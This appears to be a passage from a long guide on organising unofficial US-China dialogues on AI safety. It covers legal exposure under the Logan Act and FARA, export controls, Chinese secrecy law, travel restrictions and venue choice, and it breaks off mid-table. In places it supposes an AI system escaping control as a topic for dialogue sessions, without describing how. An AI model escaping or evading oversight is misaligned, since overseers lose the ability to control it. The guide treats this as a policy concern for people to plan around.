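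Organizers can check their independence by recording who asked for each limit on the agenda. Both hosts might leave out chip controls because the argument would take up the whole meeting, or because a ministry threatened to stop its experts from attending. In the second case, the government has shaped the dialogue, as China did with Taiwan at CSCAP. The hosts may still decide that the concession is worth making, but they should not describe the agenda as fully independent.

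### How to avoid seeming to negotiate

Jones's rule is that Track II participants do not represent the state and should not try to. An organizer can apply it at three points.

The invitation should address people as individuals and state that they will attend without instructions. It should use "discussion" and "possible measures" instead of "negotiation" and "commitments". It should also ask invitees to tell both hosts about any government post they hold or any current government contract they have on the subject. Disclosure matters particularly for institutes that do commissioned research.

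At the start of the meeting, the facilitator should repeat the rule aloud in both languages, perhaps as "We speak for ourselves. Nothing we say here commits a government." Any official observers would then introduce themselves and explain why they are there. This won't convince anyone who already believes the meeting is a back channel, but it gives participants agreed words to cite when a colleague starts to speak as "Washington" or "Beijing".

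After the meeting, the hosts should write a short joint note and send it to both capitals on the same day. For a session on escaped AI systems, the note could list the facts that participants thought a government should share in the first 72 hours, and the facts they disagreed on. The hosts would not identify speakers, and they would state that neither government had approved the ideas. Each host would tell the other which offices had received the note.

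Governments that receive the same notes may still learn different things from participants. Former officials will still talk to old colleagues, and Chinese participants may have to write reports that their American counterparts never see. The hosts can't control these exchanges, but they can ask participants not to present one another's opinions as government positions. If officials on one side receive a longer briefing, the hosts should offer the same material to the other side.

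### How the work changed in 2026

Some participants told KPBS in September 2026 that the Trump administration was less engaged with Track II than earlier administrations, and that this made their work harder. The report doesn't name them or describe what had changed, so the claim rests on their impressions. In the same report, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that unofficial dialogues need some government support on both sides. He saw a vacuum of leadership that the dialogues could not fill, and said they could only buy time and prepare for new official contacts.

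Samm Sacks wanted the two governments to signal at a high level that they needed to address AI safety together. The September summit partly did this by creating an official AI dialogue, and in November Bessent chose to give a speech about it to the National Committee. His choice suggests that the administration was willing to be seen with a Track II organizer, but it doesn't show that the administration was asking experts for ideas or reading their reports.

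The official dialogue gives unofficial groups something more definite to contribute to. On 20 November, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is an American official's account, and "involved" could mean several things. A person might have to approve every strike, or might only set the rules under which a machine chooses targets. Retired officers and weapons testers could work through these possibilities in far more detail than the presidents can.

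Official talks make briefings more urgent. Before they began, a Track II proposal had little to disrupt. Now a proposal on a question that officials are negotiating might look like a second American or Chinese offer. Organizers should check the official timetable before they set a date, and ask officials which questions they have already begun to negotiate. A group can still discuss those questions, but it should make clear that it is offering options and has no position on which one the governments should choose.

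Briefing Beijing matters as much as briefing Washington. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in 2024, says in WBOI's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Chinese officials in Geneva sought geopolitical advantage and did not take AI risk seriously. He also thinks a body of Chinese researchers now takes the danger more seriously than before. His description of Geneva gives only the American side. But if he is right about the researchers, they may be able to persuade Chinese officials of risks that the officials would dismiss if only Americans raised them.

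## What legal and security risks do participants run?

Neither the United States nor China bans its citizens from attending unofficial dialogues, and none of the prosecutions described below resulted from an AI dialogue. The risks come mostly from what people do around a meeting, such as arranging appointments with officials, sending an unpublished file, or carrying a work phone across a border. Chinese participants face more danger, because their government can stop them from travelling and punishes breaches of secrecy harshly. Americans are more likely to face paperwork, suspicion and legal bills.

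None of this is legal advice. Several of the rules changed in 2025 and 2026, and an organizer needs a lawyer in each country.

### The Logan Act

Opponents of unofficial diplomacy often cite the Logan Act. Congress passed it in 1799 after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor, sailed to France on his own initiative during an undeclared naval war. The Act makes it a crime for a US citizen to communicate with a foreign government without US authority if the citizen intends to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to "defeat the measures of the United States". The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both.

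Prosecutors have never won a conviction under the Logan Act. *The Logan Act* (2020), a Department of Justice legal opinion written for the attorney general, lists only two indictments. In 1803 a grand jury indicted a Kentucky farmer for a newspaper article that favored an alliance with France. In 1852 another grand jury indicted Jonas Levy, who had written to Mexico's president urging him to reject a treaty. Prosecutors dropped that case when the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter.

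The Justice Department supported repealing the Logan Act in 1978, but concluded in a 2020 opinion that the law is constitutional and enforceable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) gives more weight to doubts about the law's constitutionality. In 1964 a federal court suggested that the Act's wording might be unconstitutionally vague, and a modern court might also find that it restricts too much speech.

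A participant who urged Chinese officials to resist US chip controls would come close to what the Act forbids. A scientist who explained to Chinese academics how to test a model would be much further from it, because she wouldn't be trying to defeat a US policy. But the Act also covers indirect contact and a foreign government's "agents", so a prosecutor might argue that it covers contact with an institute that works for Chinese ministries.

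The State Department has occasionally used the Act to restrict travel. In 1917 it refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, but said it would not invoke the Act against people at unofficial conferences that discussed peace in the abstract and did not try to interfere in the terms of a settlement. Most Track II meetings fit that description fairly well, although the statement is old and concerned another war.

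Prosecution under the Act is a remote risk. Political opponents are much more likely to cite it to embarrass a participant. Under the Justice Department's reading, the executive branch can authorize private citizens to talk to a foreign government without formally appointing them. Organizers are therefore safer if they keep officials informed, although notifying officials does not amount to getting their permission.

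### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is a more practical concern for American hosts. It requires agents of foreign principals to register with the Justice Department and report their activities. A foreign principal can be any foreign person or organization, including a university. Someone who willfully fails to register can face up to five years in prison.

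An American can become a foreign agent under US law without a contract or payment. According to the law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a "request" from a foreign principal may be enough if the American then tries to influence US policy or represents the principal before officials. Hosting a conference or distributing a policy report on a foreign principal's behalf could also count.

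A Chinese institute might ask its American co-host to arrange meetings at the Treasury for its delegation. Covington says the Justice Department sees this kind of favor as core activity under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The joint note that two hosts send to their capitals after a meeting could cause a similar problem if the American host delivers it at the Chinese host's request. The American host should decide for itself whether to brief US officials and present the briefing as its own work. Chinese scholars who want appointments in Washington can request them directly.

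#### The academic exemption

FARA's academic exemption, which universities and think tanks often hope will cover them, applies to people who engage "only" in genuine religious, scholastic, academic or scientific pursuits, or the fine arts (official text, GovInfo). Justice Department regulations deny it to anyone who engages in political activities for a foreign principal, including trying to influence the American public on a question of policy. A seminar on detecting faults in AI models would probably qualify for the exemption, but a dialogue that ends with recommendations to both governments might not.

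Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) describes scrutiny of nonprofits as a recurring theme of the opinions the Justice Department released that year. Some organizations rely on the FARA exemption for activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest".

One of the department's opinions should especially worry dialogue organizers. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) describes a US nonprofit that planned to hold a conference abroad with a foreign organization. They would work together on the agenda and outcomes, and the nonprofit would pay for US policymakers and journalists to attend. In October 2024 the department advised the nonprofit to register. It treated the travel payments as spending on behalf of a foreign principal and thought the activities mainly served foreign interests. Holding the conference outside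 the United States did not exempt the nonprofit.

The department briefly posted this opinion online with 16 others in 2025, then removed them. An advisory opinion concerns one organization's facts, but many Track II hosts do something similar. In a later, more favorable opinion from June 2025, the department accepted that an American organization set up to build on a foreign body's work could avoid registration if its advocacy advanced its own US mission and no foreign government directed it.

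Before a meeting, American hosts should record who proposed each part of the agenda and how the dialogue serves American interests, such as by making AI-enabled cyberattacks on US hospitals less likely. They should ask a lawyer before paying for American officials or journalists to attend, since using its own money did not protect the nonprofit.

Registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is a form of disclosure, and a registered host could still run a dialogue. But FARA requires registered agents to label the material they distribute, and a participant whose papers carry that label would find it hard to persuade officials that she speaks only for herself.

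#### How the government enforces FARA

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", but civil enforcement continued. That September, President Trump directed investigators to use FARA against non-governmental organizations and people with close foreign ties, as part of a campaign against political violence. The order gives prosecutors a reason to look at foreign-linked nonprofits, though it was not aimed at academic dialogues.

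The Justice Department warned the public again about FARA's penalties on 16 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *FARA's Future*. It was considering regulations that might widen some exemptions. Bowman and Ginsburg (2026) still called the changes "likely" on 23 November in *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime*, so organizers should follow the existing rules and check whether the new ones have been finalized.

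Texas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Arkansas and Florida have passed their own versions of FARA since the start of 2025, according to Mondaq's *FARA And Nonprofits*. These laws typically target work for "countries of concern", including China. Their requirements differ, so a host should check the law of the state where it works as well as federal law.

The best-known recent case against a think-tank scholar involves South Korea, an American ally. In July 2024 a grand jury indicted Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst. Prosecutors allege that she wrote articles at the direction of South Korean intelligence officers, gave them nonpublic US government information and helped South Korean officials reach American ones. She contests the charges. In February 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the indictment (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). The allegations go far beyond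 attending meetings, but the case shows that scholars can face criminal charges over work that overlaps with ordinary policy research.

A related statute, Section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general. In May 2026 Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under this law to running a website at the direction of Chinese officials. A participant who accepts instructions from a Chinese ministry would risk the same charge, but one who only listens to its views would not.

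#### Senator Cruz's letter

An accusation can hurt an organization even if no charge follows. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to examine whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, should have registered under FARA. He objected to what he saw as foreign influence on American AI policy. His letter, which is public, does not establish that the institute broke the law.

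His complaint was about an institute in Britain, so organizers who add a European host to make a dialogue less controversial may still face questions about foreign influence.

### Export controls and sanctions

Sharing knowledge can count as an export under the US Export Administration Regulations, which treat conversation and visual inspection as possible ways to "release" technology. An American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen may therefore need a license, even if both are in the United States.

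The regulations exclude much of what scientists discuss. They do not apply to published information, so a participant can discuss a journal article without a license. They also do not apply to fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions.

But a talk to 30 people at a closed meeting does not count as "published". The conference exclusion covers conferences that are generally open to the interested public. An employee who describes her company's internal work on chips or model training may fall outside both exclusions. Whether she needs a license then depends on the technology and the nationality of her listeners.

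The rules on AI itself have been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Companies should have their export-control staff check technical talks against the rules in force when the talks take place.

Dialogues on military AI need more caution because separate arms-export rules can require a State Department license to help foreigners design or test weapons, and US policy is to refuse such licenses for China. A retired weapons tester can discuss the general purpose of testing, but he should get legal advice before commenting in detail on how a Chinese team tests a particular weapon, even if he uses only public information.

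Criminal cases over shared knowledge are uncommon but can lead to prison. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, of offenses that included giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year sentence. Roth was working under a military contract, so his case gives participants little reason to fear prosecution for a conceptual discussion of AI safety.

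#### When a participant's employer is on a list

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what people can send to named organizations. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed an IDAIS statement. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Americans can still talk to employees of a listed organization and give them published papers. They may need a license to send software or unpublished technical files, so they should check first.

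Treasury sanctions can be much stricter. If an organization is on the Treasury's main blocking list, Americans generally cannot pay its expenses or provide services to it. Organizers should check every participant and employer against both lists before sending invitations, and again before the meeting.

China also sanctions people who work on policy. In April 2023 it sanctioned the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and barred its leaders from visiting. An American organizer who wants hawks in the delegation should ask the Chinese host early whether those members could enter.

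### Secrecy, data and foreign nonprofits in China

Chinese security law uses broad terms, and the authorities have wide discretion in applying them. The table lists the laws most likely to affect a dialogue.

| Law | Conduct that could cause trouble | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised version in force since July 2023 | Seeking or passing on documents or data related to "national security and interests", even if they are not classified | Use published texts and do not ask for internal ones |
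| State Secrets Law, revised version in force since May 2024 | Revealing classified plans or "work secrets", a looser category of sensitive official information | Chinese participants clear their talks with their employers |
| Overseas NGO law, in force since 2017 | Running or funding an activity in mainland China without a registered office or an approved local partner | The Chinese partner files the activity with the police, usually at least 15 days ahead, or confirms that another procedure applies |
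| Data-export rules, eased in March 2024 | Sending abroad "important data" or large amounts of personal information | Use public or invented data in exercises |

The last two are mainly administrative burdens. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under separate rules, so the NGO law may affect an independent American nonprofit more than a visiting professor. The 2024 data rules exempt material that comes from academic cooperation if it contains no personal or "important" data. An ordinary participant list is unlikely to need a government security assessment, though a log of attacks on a Chinese power company might.

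Espionage cases are rarer but far more dangerous, and some have involved people whose work resembled Track II diplomacy. In December 2018, after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization. Canada regarded the detention as arbitrary. China released him in September 2021, when the executive was allowed to go home. In 2019 China held Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese history professor visiting Beijing, for about two months, even though a Chinese research body had invited him.

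The most worrying case for Chinese participants is that of Dong Yuyu, an editor at the newspaper *Guangming Daily* who often met foreign diplomats and journalists. Police detained him in 2022 after he had lunch with a Japanese diplomat, and in November 2024 a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years for espionage. His family says he was doing ordinary journalism. Since the authorities disclosed little evidence, outsiders cannot judge the charge, but the case gives any Chinese expert reason to be cautious about private contact with foreigners.

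Foreign participants can reduce that danger by limiting contact to the meeting and making sure the Chinese host knows about it. An American who wants a draft regulation should ask when it will be published instead of asking for a copy. If a Chinese colleague declines a private dinner, the American should not press her.

### Travel bans, visas and borders

China has tightened its controls on travel by AI experts since 2025, though most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, but had not banned them from going. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons.

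By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. China had long imposed such rules on leading university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending them to private companies was new. The authorities reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, and it was unclear how many they had chosen.

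In September Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported that some of these people's spouses and children also needed approval. The Business Times published the report as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). China's industry ministry did not respond to questions about either story.

Unlike an approval requirement, an exit ban stops a person from leaving at all. The Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving while officials investigated its sale to Meta. Separate rules on enforcing exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026 and cover cases including possible threats to industrial and technological security. No report links a travel restriction to an AI safety dialogue.

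These controls could still limit who attends a dialogue, and employees of leading Chinese developers may now be the hardest participants to bring abroad. An organizer should ask the Chinese host to seek permission before booking flights, and should choose a substitute for anyone who might not receive it. The organizer should not ask a participant to describe the trip as a holiday, because the participant would face the consequences if officials discovered the deception.

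#### Foreigners visiting China

Exit bans can also affect foreign visitors. In its November 2024 travel advisory, the US State Department told Americans to exercise increased caution in China because of arbitrary enforcement of local laws, including exit bans. In July 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that a Wells Fargo banker could not leave because of a criminal case. Most visitors leave without difficulty, but anyone with a business dispute, a family member under investigation or a past government job should take legal advice before accepting an invitation.

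#### Chinese experts visiting the United States

Chinese participants may have trouble entering the United States too. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American authorities had cancelled or reviewed the visas of as many as 30 Chinese scholars and policy experts over suspected intelligence links. One of them was Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University and the kind of expert a Track II organizer would naturally invite.

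A presidential proclamation of May 2020 also bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's military. A short conference visit usually requires a different type of visa, but a consular officer may still ask about those ties.

Reports of border questioning are harder to check because public accounts usually give only one side. Chinese officials complained in 2024 that American border officers had questioned and sent home Chinese students who held valid visas. In March 2025, the United States refused entry to a French scientist on his way to a conference near Houston. France's research minister said officers had found messages on his phone that criticized Trump's science policy. The Department of Homeland Security denied that politics was the reason and said he had confidential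 information from an American laboratory on his devices.

Organizers should send each foreign participant an invitation letter that states the meeting's purpose, dates and hosts. They should advise participants to answer border officers truthfully and briefly. A speaker who cannot get a visa could submit a paper or join one session online, although an online link creates its own security problems.

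### Treat intelligence collection as normal

The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand series takes intelligence collection for granted and isn't troubled by it. That attitude is sensible for information participants have decided to share, but it doesn't protect them from someone who copies a laptop or tries to recruit them. Guest and Williams did not study espionage against dialogue participants, but they called for research on how serious the problem is and how to deal with it.

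Intelligence officers have posed as academics to approach experts. In 2017, a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, online. Mallory later passed secrets to Chinese intelligence, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The approach had no connection with a Track II meeting, but someone who met a participant at a dialogue could try something similar afterwards, perhaps by offering to pay for a report on "policy trends".

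Most precautions are ordinary ones that employers already use for sensitive travel:

- *Devices.* Take a laptop and phone that hold only the material for the meeting and have no access to company code or internal messages. US border officers claim authority to search devices without a warrant, and Chinese state security officers have legal powers to inspect them. The employer should check or erase the devices on return.
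- *Permission.* Get the employer's approval in writing, with the agenda attached. Former officials may also need their old agency to review a talk. Anyone who still has a security clearance must report foreign travel and certain contacts.
- *Talks.* Have a lawyer or export-control specialist review the text and slides beforehand, then keep to them. Leave out unpublished technical detail, including in answers to questions.
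- *Approaches.* Refuse gifts of electronic devices and offers of private paid research. Report them to the employer, and tell the host if they happened at the meeting.

For example, an engineer might be preparing a talk for the session on the first 72 hours after an AI system escapes. A reviewer would remove a slide showing how her company detects intruders, since the audience could learn how to avoid detection. If someone asked about the company's methods over dinner, she would say that she cannot discuss its defenses, as she had agreed with her employer.

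Both delegations should receive the same security instructions. If the Americans arrive with empty laptops without explanation, their hosts may take it as an insult. A notice recommending clean devices for everyone avoids this and also protects Chinese participants from American intelligence services.

### Harm to careers and reputations

Damage to a participant's career is more likely than a conviction, though there is no good count of such cases. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as improperly engaging with an adversary, which could reduce the influence of people who care about safety. They advise organizers to explain why rivals sometimes need to cooperate and to give past examples. Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the Thailand series, told DefenseScoop that he understands the criticism of such talks and can be cynical about them himself.

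An investigation can do lasting harm even if the case fails. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with concealing his ties to China. He spent a year on leave before they dropped the charges. Chen is a naturalized US citizen born in China, and scientists with that background may reasonably fear that officials will view their attendance at a meeting with more suspicion than a colleague's.

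Prosecutors can also cite a person's contact with foreign officials when charging them with something else. In 2025 they charged Ashley Tellis, a prominent strategic affairs scholar in Washington, with unlawfully keeping classified documents. Their court papers also described his meals with Chinese officials, although prosecutors did not charge him with giving those officials anything. A judge dismissed the case in April 2026 because prosecutors had used the wrong provision, according to Lokmat Times' *Indian-American expert Ashley Tellis espionage case dismissed by US judge* (2026). The dismissal was without prejudice, so prosecutors could bring a new charge.

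US law also requires retired military officers to get approval before they accept paid work from a foreign government, and a Chinese public university may count as part of one. An officer invited by such a university should ask about fees and travel expenses before accepting, and it is usually simplest to take no money from the Chinese host.

Established professors and retired officials can usually withstand some criticism. A doctoral student who hopes to work for the US government faces a greater risk, because she may have to list foreign contacts when she applies for a security clearance. A Chinese employee of an AI company may risk losing her permission to travel. Organizers should explain these risks before people accept, and should let anyone decline without giving a reason. Participants may also want their names kept out of public documents, but secrecy can look suspicious later. It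 also does not remove any duty to tell an employer or a government about their participation.

The invitation should also state who would pay for a lawyer if a participant were investigated because of the dialogue. MIT paid for Chen's defense, but a freelance researcher or retired official may have no institution to do so. Organizers who invite such participants should either budget for legal costs or make clear that they cannot cover them.

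## Where should the meetings be held?

Most unofficial dialogues do best in a third country that both delegations can enter easily. A meeting in China or the United States makes sense mainly when the organizer wants officials there to hear the results. Participants also have to obey the host country's border, data and security laws.

Organizers often ask for a "neutral" venue, but they can mean four things by it:

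- *A trusted state:* both governments have reasonably good relations with the host country.
- *An open border:* members of both delegations can get in.
- *An independent site:* neither side runs the building or can easily monitor it.
- *A disinterested host:* the host gains nothing from one outcome over another.

Few places meet all four conditions. In 2024 Brookings wrote that it and Tsinghua had met "in neutral countries", but they had just met in Munich, and Germany is an American ally in NATO. Chinese participants also need a visa to go there, while Americans don't. Munich is outside both the United States and China, so the phrase Brookings (2025) used, "third countries", is more accurate.

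Meeting in a third country doesn't guarantee privacy. It makes monitoring harder for both rivals' intelligence services, but it also gives the host country's service a chance to monitor the talks.

### What makes a good venue

Guest and colleagues take four criteria for a venue from Peter Jones's handbook. It should be easy to reach, which depends on visas as well as flights. Some scientists missed Pugwash meetings because they couldn't get visas. It should be comfortable, so that participants are rested and feel that the hosts value their time. It should be neutral, so that neither side seems to have more symbolic control. And it should give participants room for informal contact, such as shared meals and excursions, which is why Pugwash had a busy social program.

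These criteria come from Jones's experience of running dialogues. Nobody seems to have tested them by comparing similar meetings in different places.

Sitra's *Venue and practical matters*, a Finnish guide to civic dialogue, raises the useful question of what a venue symbolizes to the participants. The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house whose foundation works for the renewal of "democratic societies, states and alliances". A Chinese official might object to that description, but Andrew Yao and at least three other scientists from Chinese institutions signed the meeting's statement.

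### Where the dialogues have met

| Series | Place and date | Local host or partner |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Beijing, October 2019 | Tsinghua CISS |
| | Munich, February 2024 and February 2025 | — |
| Military-AI series | Thailand, May 2024 | Not named |
| IDAIS | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation |
| | Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI |
| | Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute |
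| | Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| | London, 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Digital economy dialogue | Beijing, October 2025 | China-U.S. Green Fund |

Gardels places the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park, but the organizers put it at Ditchley Park. He may have been thinking of the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley in early November 2023. CHAI, a Berkeley research center that helped organize the meeting, wrote on 31 October in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) that the scientists had met "earlier this month", so 31 October is the date of their statement rather than the meeting.

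IDAIS has alternated between Europe and China. Taking turns as host is another way to be fair, since no single meeting has to be in a neutral place. But none of the meetings in the table took place in the United States, so American participants have always had to travel. This may be because Chinese scientists can't count on getting US visas.

An organizer who can't find a state with equal ties to both rivals can look for one where their officials already meet. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, but the US and Chinese governments both use it as a meeting place. In January 2024, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok, according to South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

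### Meeting on one side's soil

The main benefit of meeting in one of the rival states is access to people who would not travel, such as the senior officials and chief executives whom the IDAIS scientists met in Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) identifies Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI, as one of the executives. The scientists had similar meetings in Shanghai in 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The organizers mention no serving Chinese officials among the policymakers who came to Venice.

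The location also seems to affect who attends. Nobody with a listed post at a Chinese company or investment firm signed the Ditchley Park statement, while four such people signed in Beijing, one in Venice and two in Shanghai. The numbers are small, and the organizers may have invited more executives to the meetings in China. But travel is an obvious explanation, and China's tighter travel controls make it a bigger obstacle. An engineer at a leading Chinese developer may need official approval to attend a meeting in Singapore, but not one in Shanghai.

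When one side hosts, the visitors face most of the drawbacks. The host country's security services can monitor a local hotel more easily than one abroad, and visitors to China have to consider exit bans and the security of their devices. The home side can also bring more people, as the Chinese side did at the digital economy dialogue in Beijing.

The local partner affects how a meeting looks to outsiders. The Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted IDAIS in 2024, gets money from the central government and the city of Beijing, and develops advanced models. It has been on the US Entity List since 2025. The 2024 meeting broke no rule, but an American scientist who attended might now have to explain who the host was.

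China also has its own plans for governing AI. In July 2026 it became home to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, West need to cooperate on setting global AI governing standards*. Critics could portray a dialogue in Shanghai as support for those plans. The two hosts could reduce this risk by keeping the meeting away from the organization's events and saying in the invitation that they have no connection with it.

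### Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

In 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested Singapore and Switzerland because both had fairly good relations with the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a plausible host in the Gulf, since it has close ties with both powers and good air connections. The visa rules below apply to short visits on ordinary passports. They can change quickly, so organizers should check them with each consulate.

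| | Singapore | Switzerland | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese visitors | No visa since February 2024 | Need a Schengen visa | No visa since January 2018 |
| American visitors | No visa | No visa | No visa in advance |
| Ties with the United States | Close defense partner, but not a treaty ally | Outside NATO | Hosts American forces and buys American AI chips |
| Ties with China | Extensive trade and investment | Free-trade agreement since 2014 | Extensive trade; Washington has pressed it to limit technology ties |
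| Interest in AI diplomacy | Wants to bring the world's AI safety researchers together | Home to UN bodies that work on AI | Wants to become a major AI power |

#### Singapore

Singapore already brings together many of the people an AI dialogue needs. It held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 18–19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the report that followed, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. IDAIS has never had such a balanced list of companies among its signers, although the list of contributors doesn't prove that these people met in person.

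Singapore has its own interests as a host, however. Four of the seven members of the report's secretariat work for its government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The companion report on AI agents discusses Singapore's governance rules alongside those of the United States, China and the European Union, which is prominent treatment for a small state. These interests are mostly harmless to a dialogue, because Singapore gains from any successful meeting and has little reason to favor one rival. But its officials may want publicity or a seat in the room, and the organizer should agree with them on both before accepting their help.

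#### Switzerland

Geneva is the best choice for a group that wants other governments to hear its ideas. In the summer of 2026, all 193 UN member states met there for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A few weeks earlier, R. David Edelman of the Brookings team and Xiao Qian of CISS had spoken together at a UN conference there. Edelman told Brookings that delegates kept insisting that talks between the United States and China belong within a global dialogue. He also heard proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

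That audience could distract a group meeting to compare tests for AI models. Edelman warns that "intergovernmental" usually means companies and civil society are not invited, so an unofficial group with company members needs its own meeting outside the UN program. Geneva's other drawback is that Chinese participants need a Schengen visa, which they should apply for early.

#### The UAE

The UAE is the easiest of the three to call neutral, but it may also have the most at stake. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company that had agreed to reduce its ties to China. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. Because the UAE depends on US export licenses, it has a strong interest in any discussion of chips or computing power.

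The UAE is also a difficult place for sensitive research. In 2018 the authorities detained Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been interviewing people about Emirati security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, which he denied, and the president pardoned him days later. Regional conflict is another risk. In June 2025 an Iranian missile attack on an American base in Qatar briefly closed much of the Gulf's airspace. The UAE could suit a short meeting on a topic such as criminals' use of AI, but it would be a poor place to discuss military AI or chips.

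### Meeting beside a larger conference

The twelfth Brookings–Tsinghua round took place in Munich on 13–14 February 2025, and the Munich Security Conference opened there on the 14th. The timing was probably deliberate, because the group had also met in Munich the previous February, though the Center for International Security and Strategy doesn't connect the two events in its account. Senior people who would not fly to Germany for a small dialogue may already be there for the conference. At the 2026 conference, Fu Ying, who had spoken at the 2025 round, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

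IDAIS has used similar timing. Its 2025 meeting in Shanghai ended the day before the city's World AI Conference opened. AI Safety Connect, which brings policymakers and researchers together, schedules its events around AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch. The assembly meets in New York, though, so Chinese experts need US visas to attend events there.

When a dialogue is held alongside a conference, busy participants may leave early or treat it as a minor appointment. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, organizations had to hastily arrange sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The organizer should therefore book a separate building months ahead and finish the dialogue before the conference starts.

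A dispute over the conference can also affect the dialogue. In March 2026, several Chinese scientific groups boycotted a leading AI conference because it had used a US sanctions list to bar some scholars from submitting papers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. Chinese members of a dialogue held alongside the conference would have had to choose between missing the dialogue and seeming to break the boycott.

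### Meeting online

Online meetings avoid visas, travel permits and most of the cost. On 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University's CISS held a virtual dialogue. Its two sessions covered US–China cooperation and the spread of AI in developing countries. Each institution supplied one co-chair, one moderator and a speaker for each session. Scott Singer of Carnegie explained how Americans assess the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host the 2025 China-U.S. Track* (2025) reports that participants agreed that safety standards need closer coordination and discussed global monitoring of AI misuse by non-state actors.

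This was a respectable result for an online meeting, but CISS describes broad agreement rather than detailed work. In Munich two months earlier, nearly 40 people had discussed more than 20 terms, compared risk scenarios, run a simulation and continued talking over dinner. Few online meetings could fit all that in. In April, 8 a.m. in Washington is 8 p.m. in Beijing, so a session can last only a few hours before somebody is too tired. Participants may also speak more cautiously online because they can't tell who is listening off camera or recording the call.

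The Carnegie and CISS co-chairs named meetings in third countries as a way to keep cooperation going. Online sessions work best for tasks that need little privacy, such as editing a glossary or agreeing on an agenda.

### A worked choice

Suppose two delegations of 15 want to spend three days on the loss-of-control questions outlined earlier, and can meet in Singapore, Geneva or Beijing. The scores below, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), are illustrative judgments that another organizer might reasonably change.

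| Criterion | Singapore | Geneva | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of travel | 4 | 3 | 3 |
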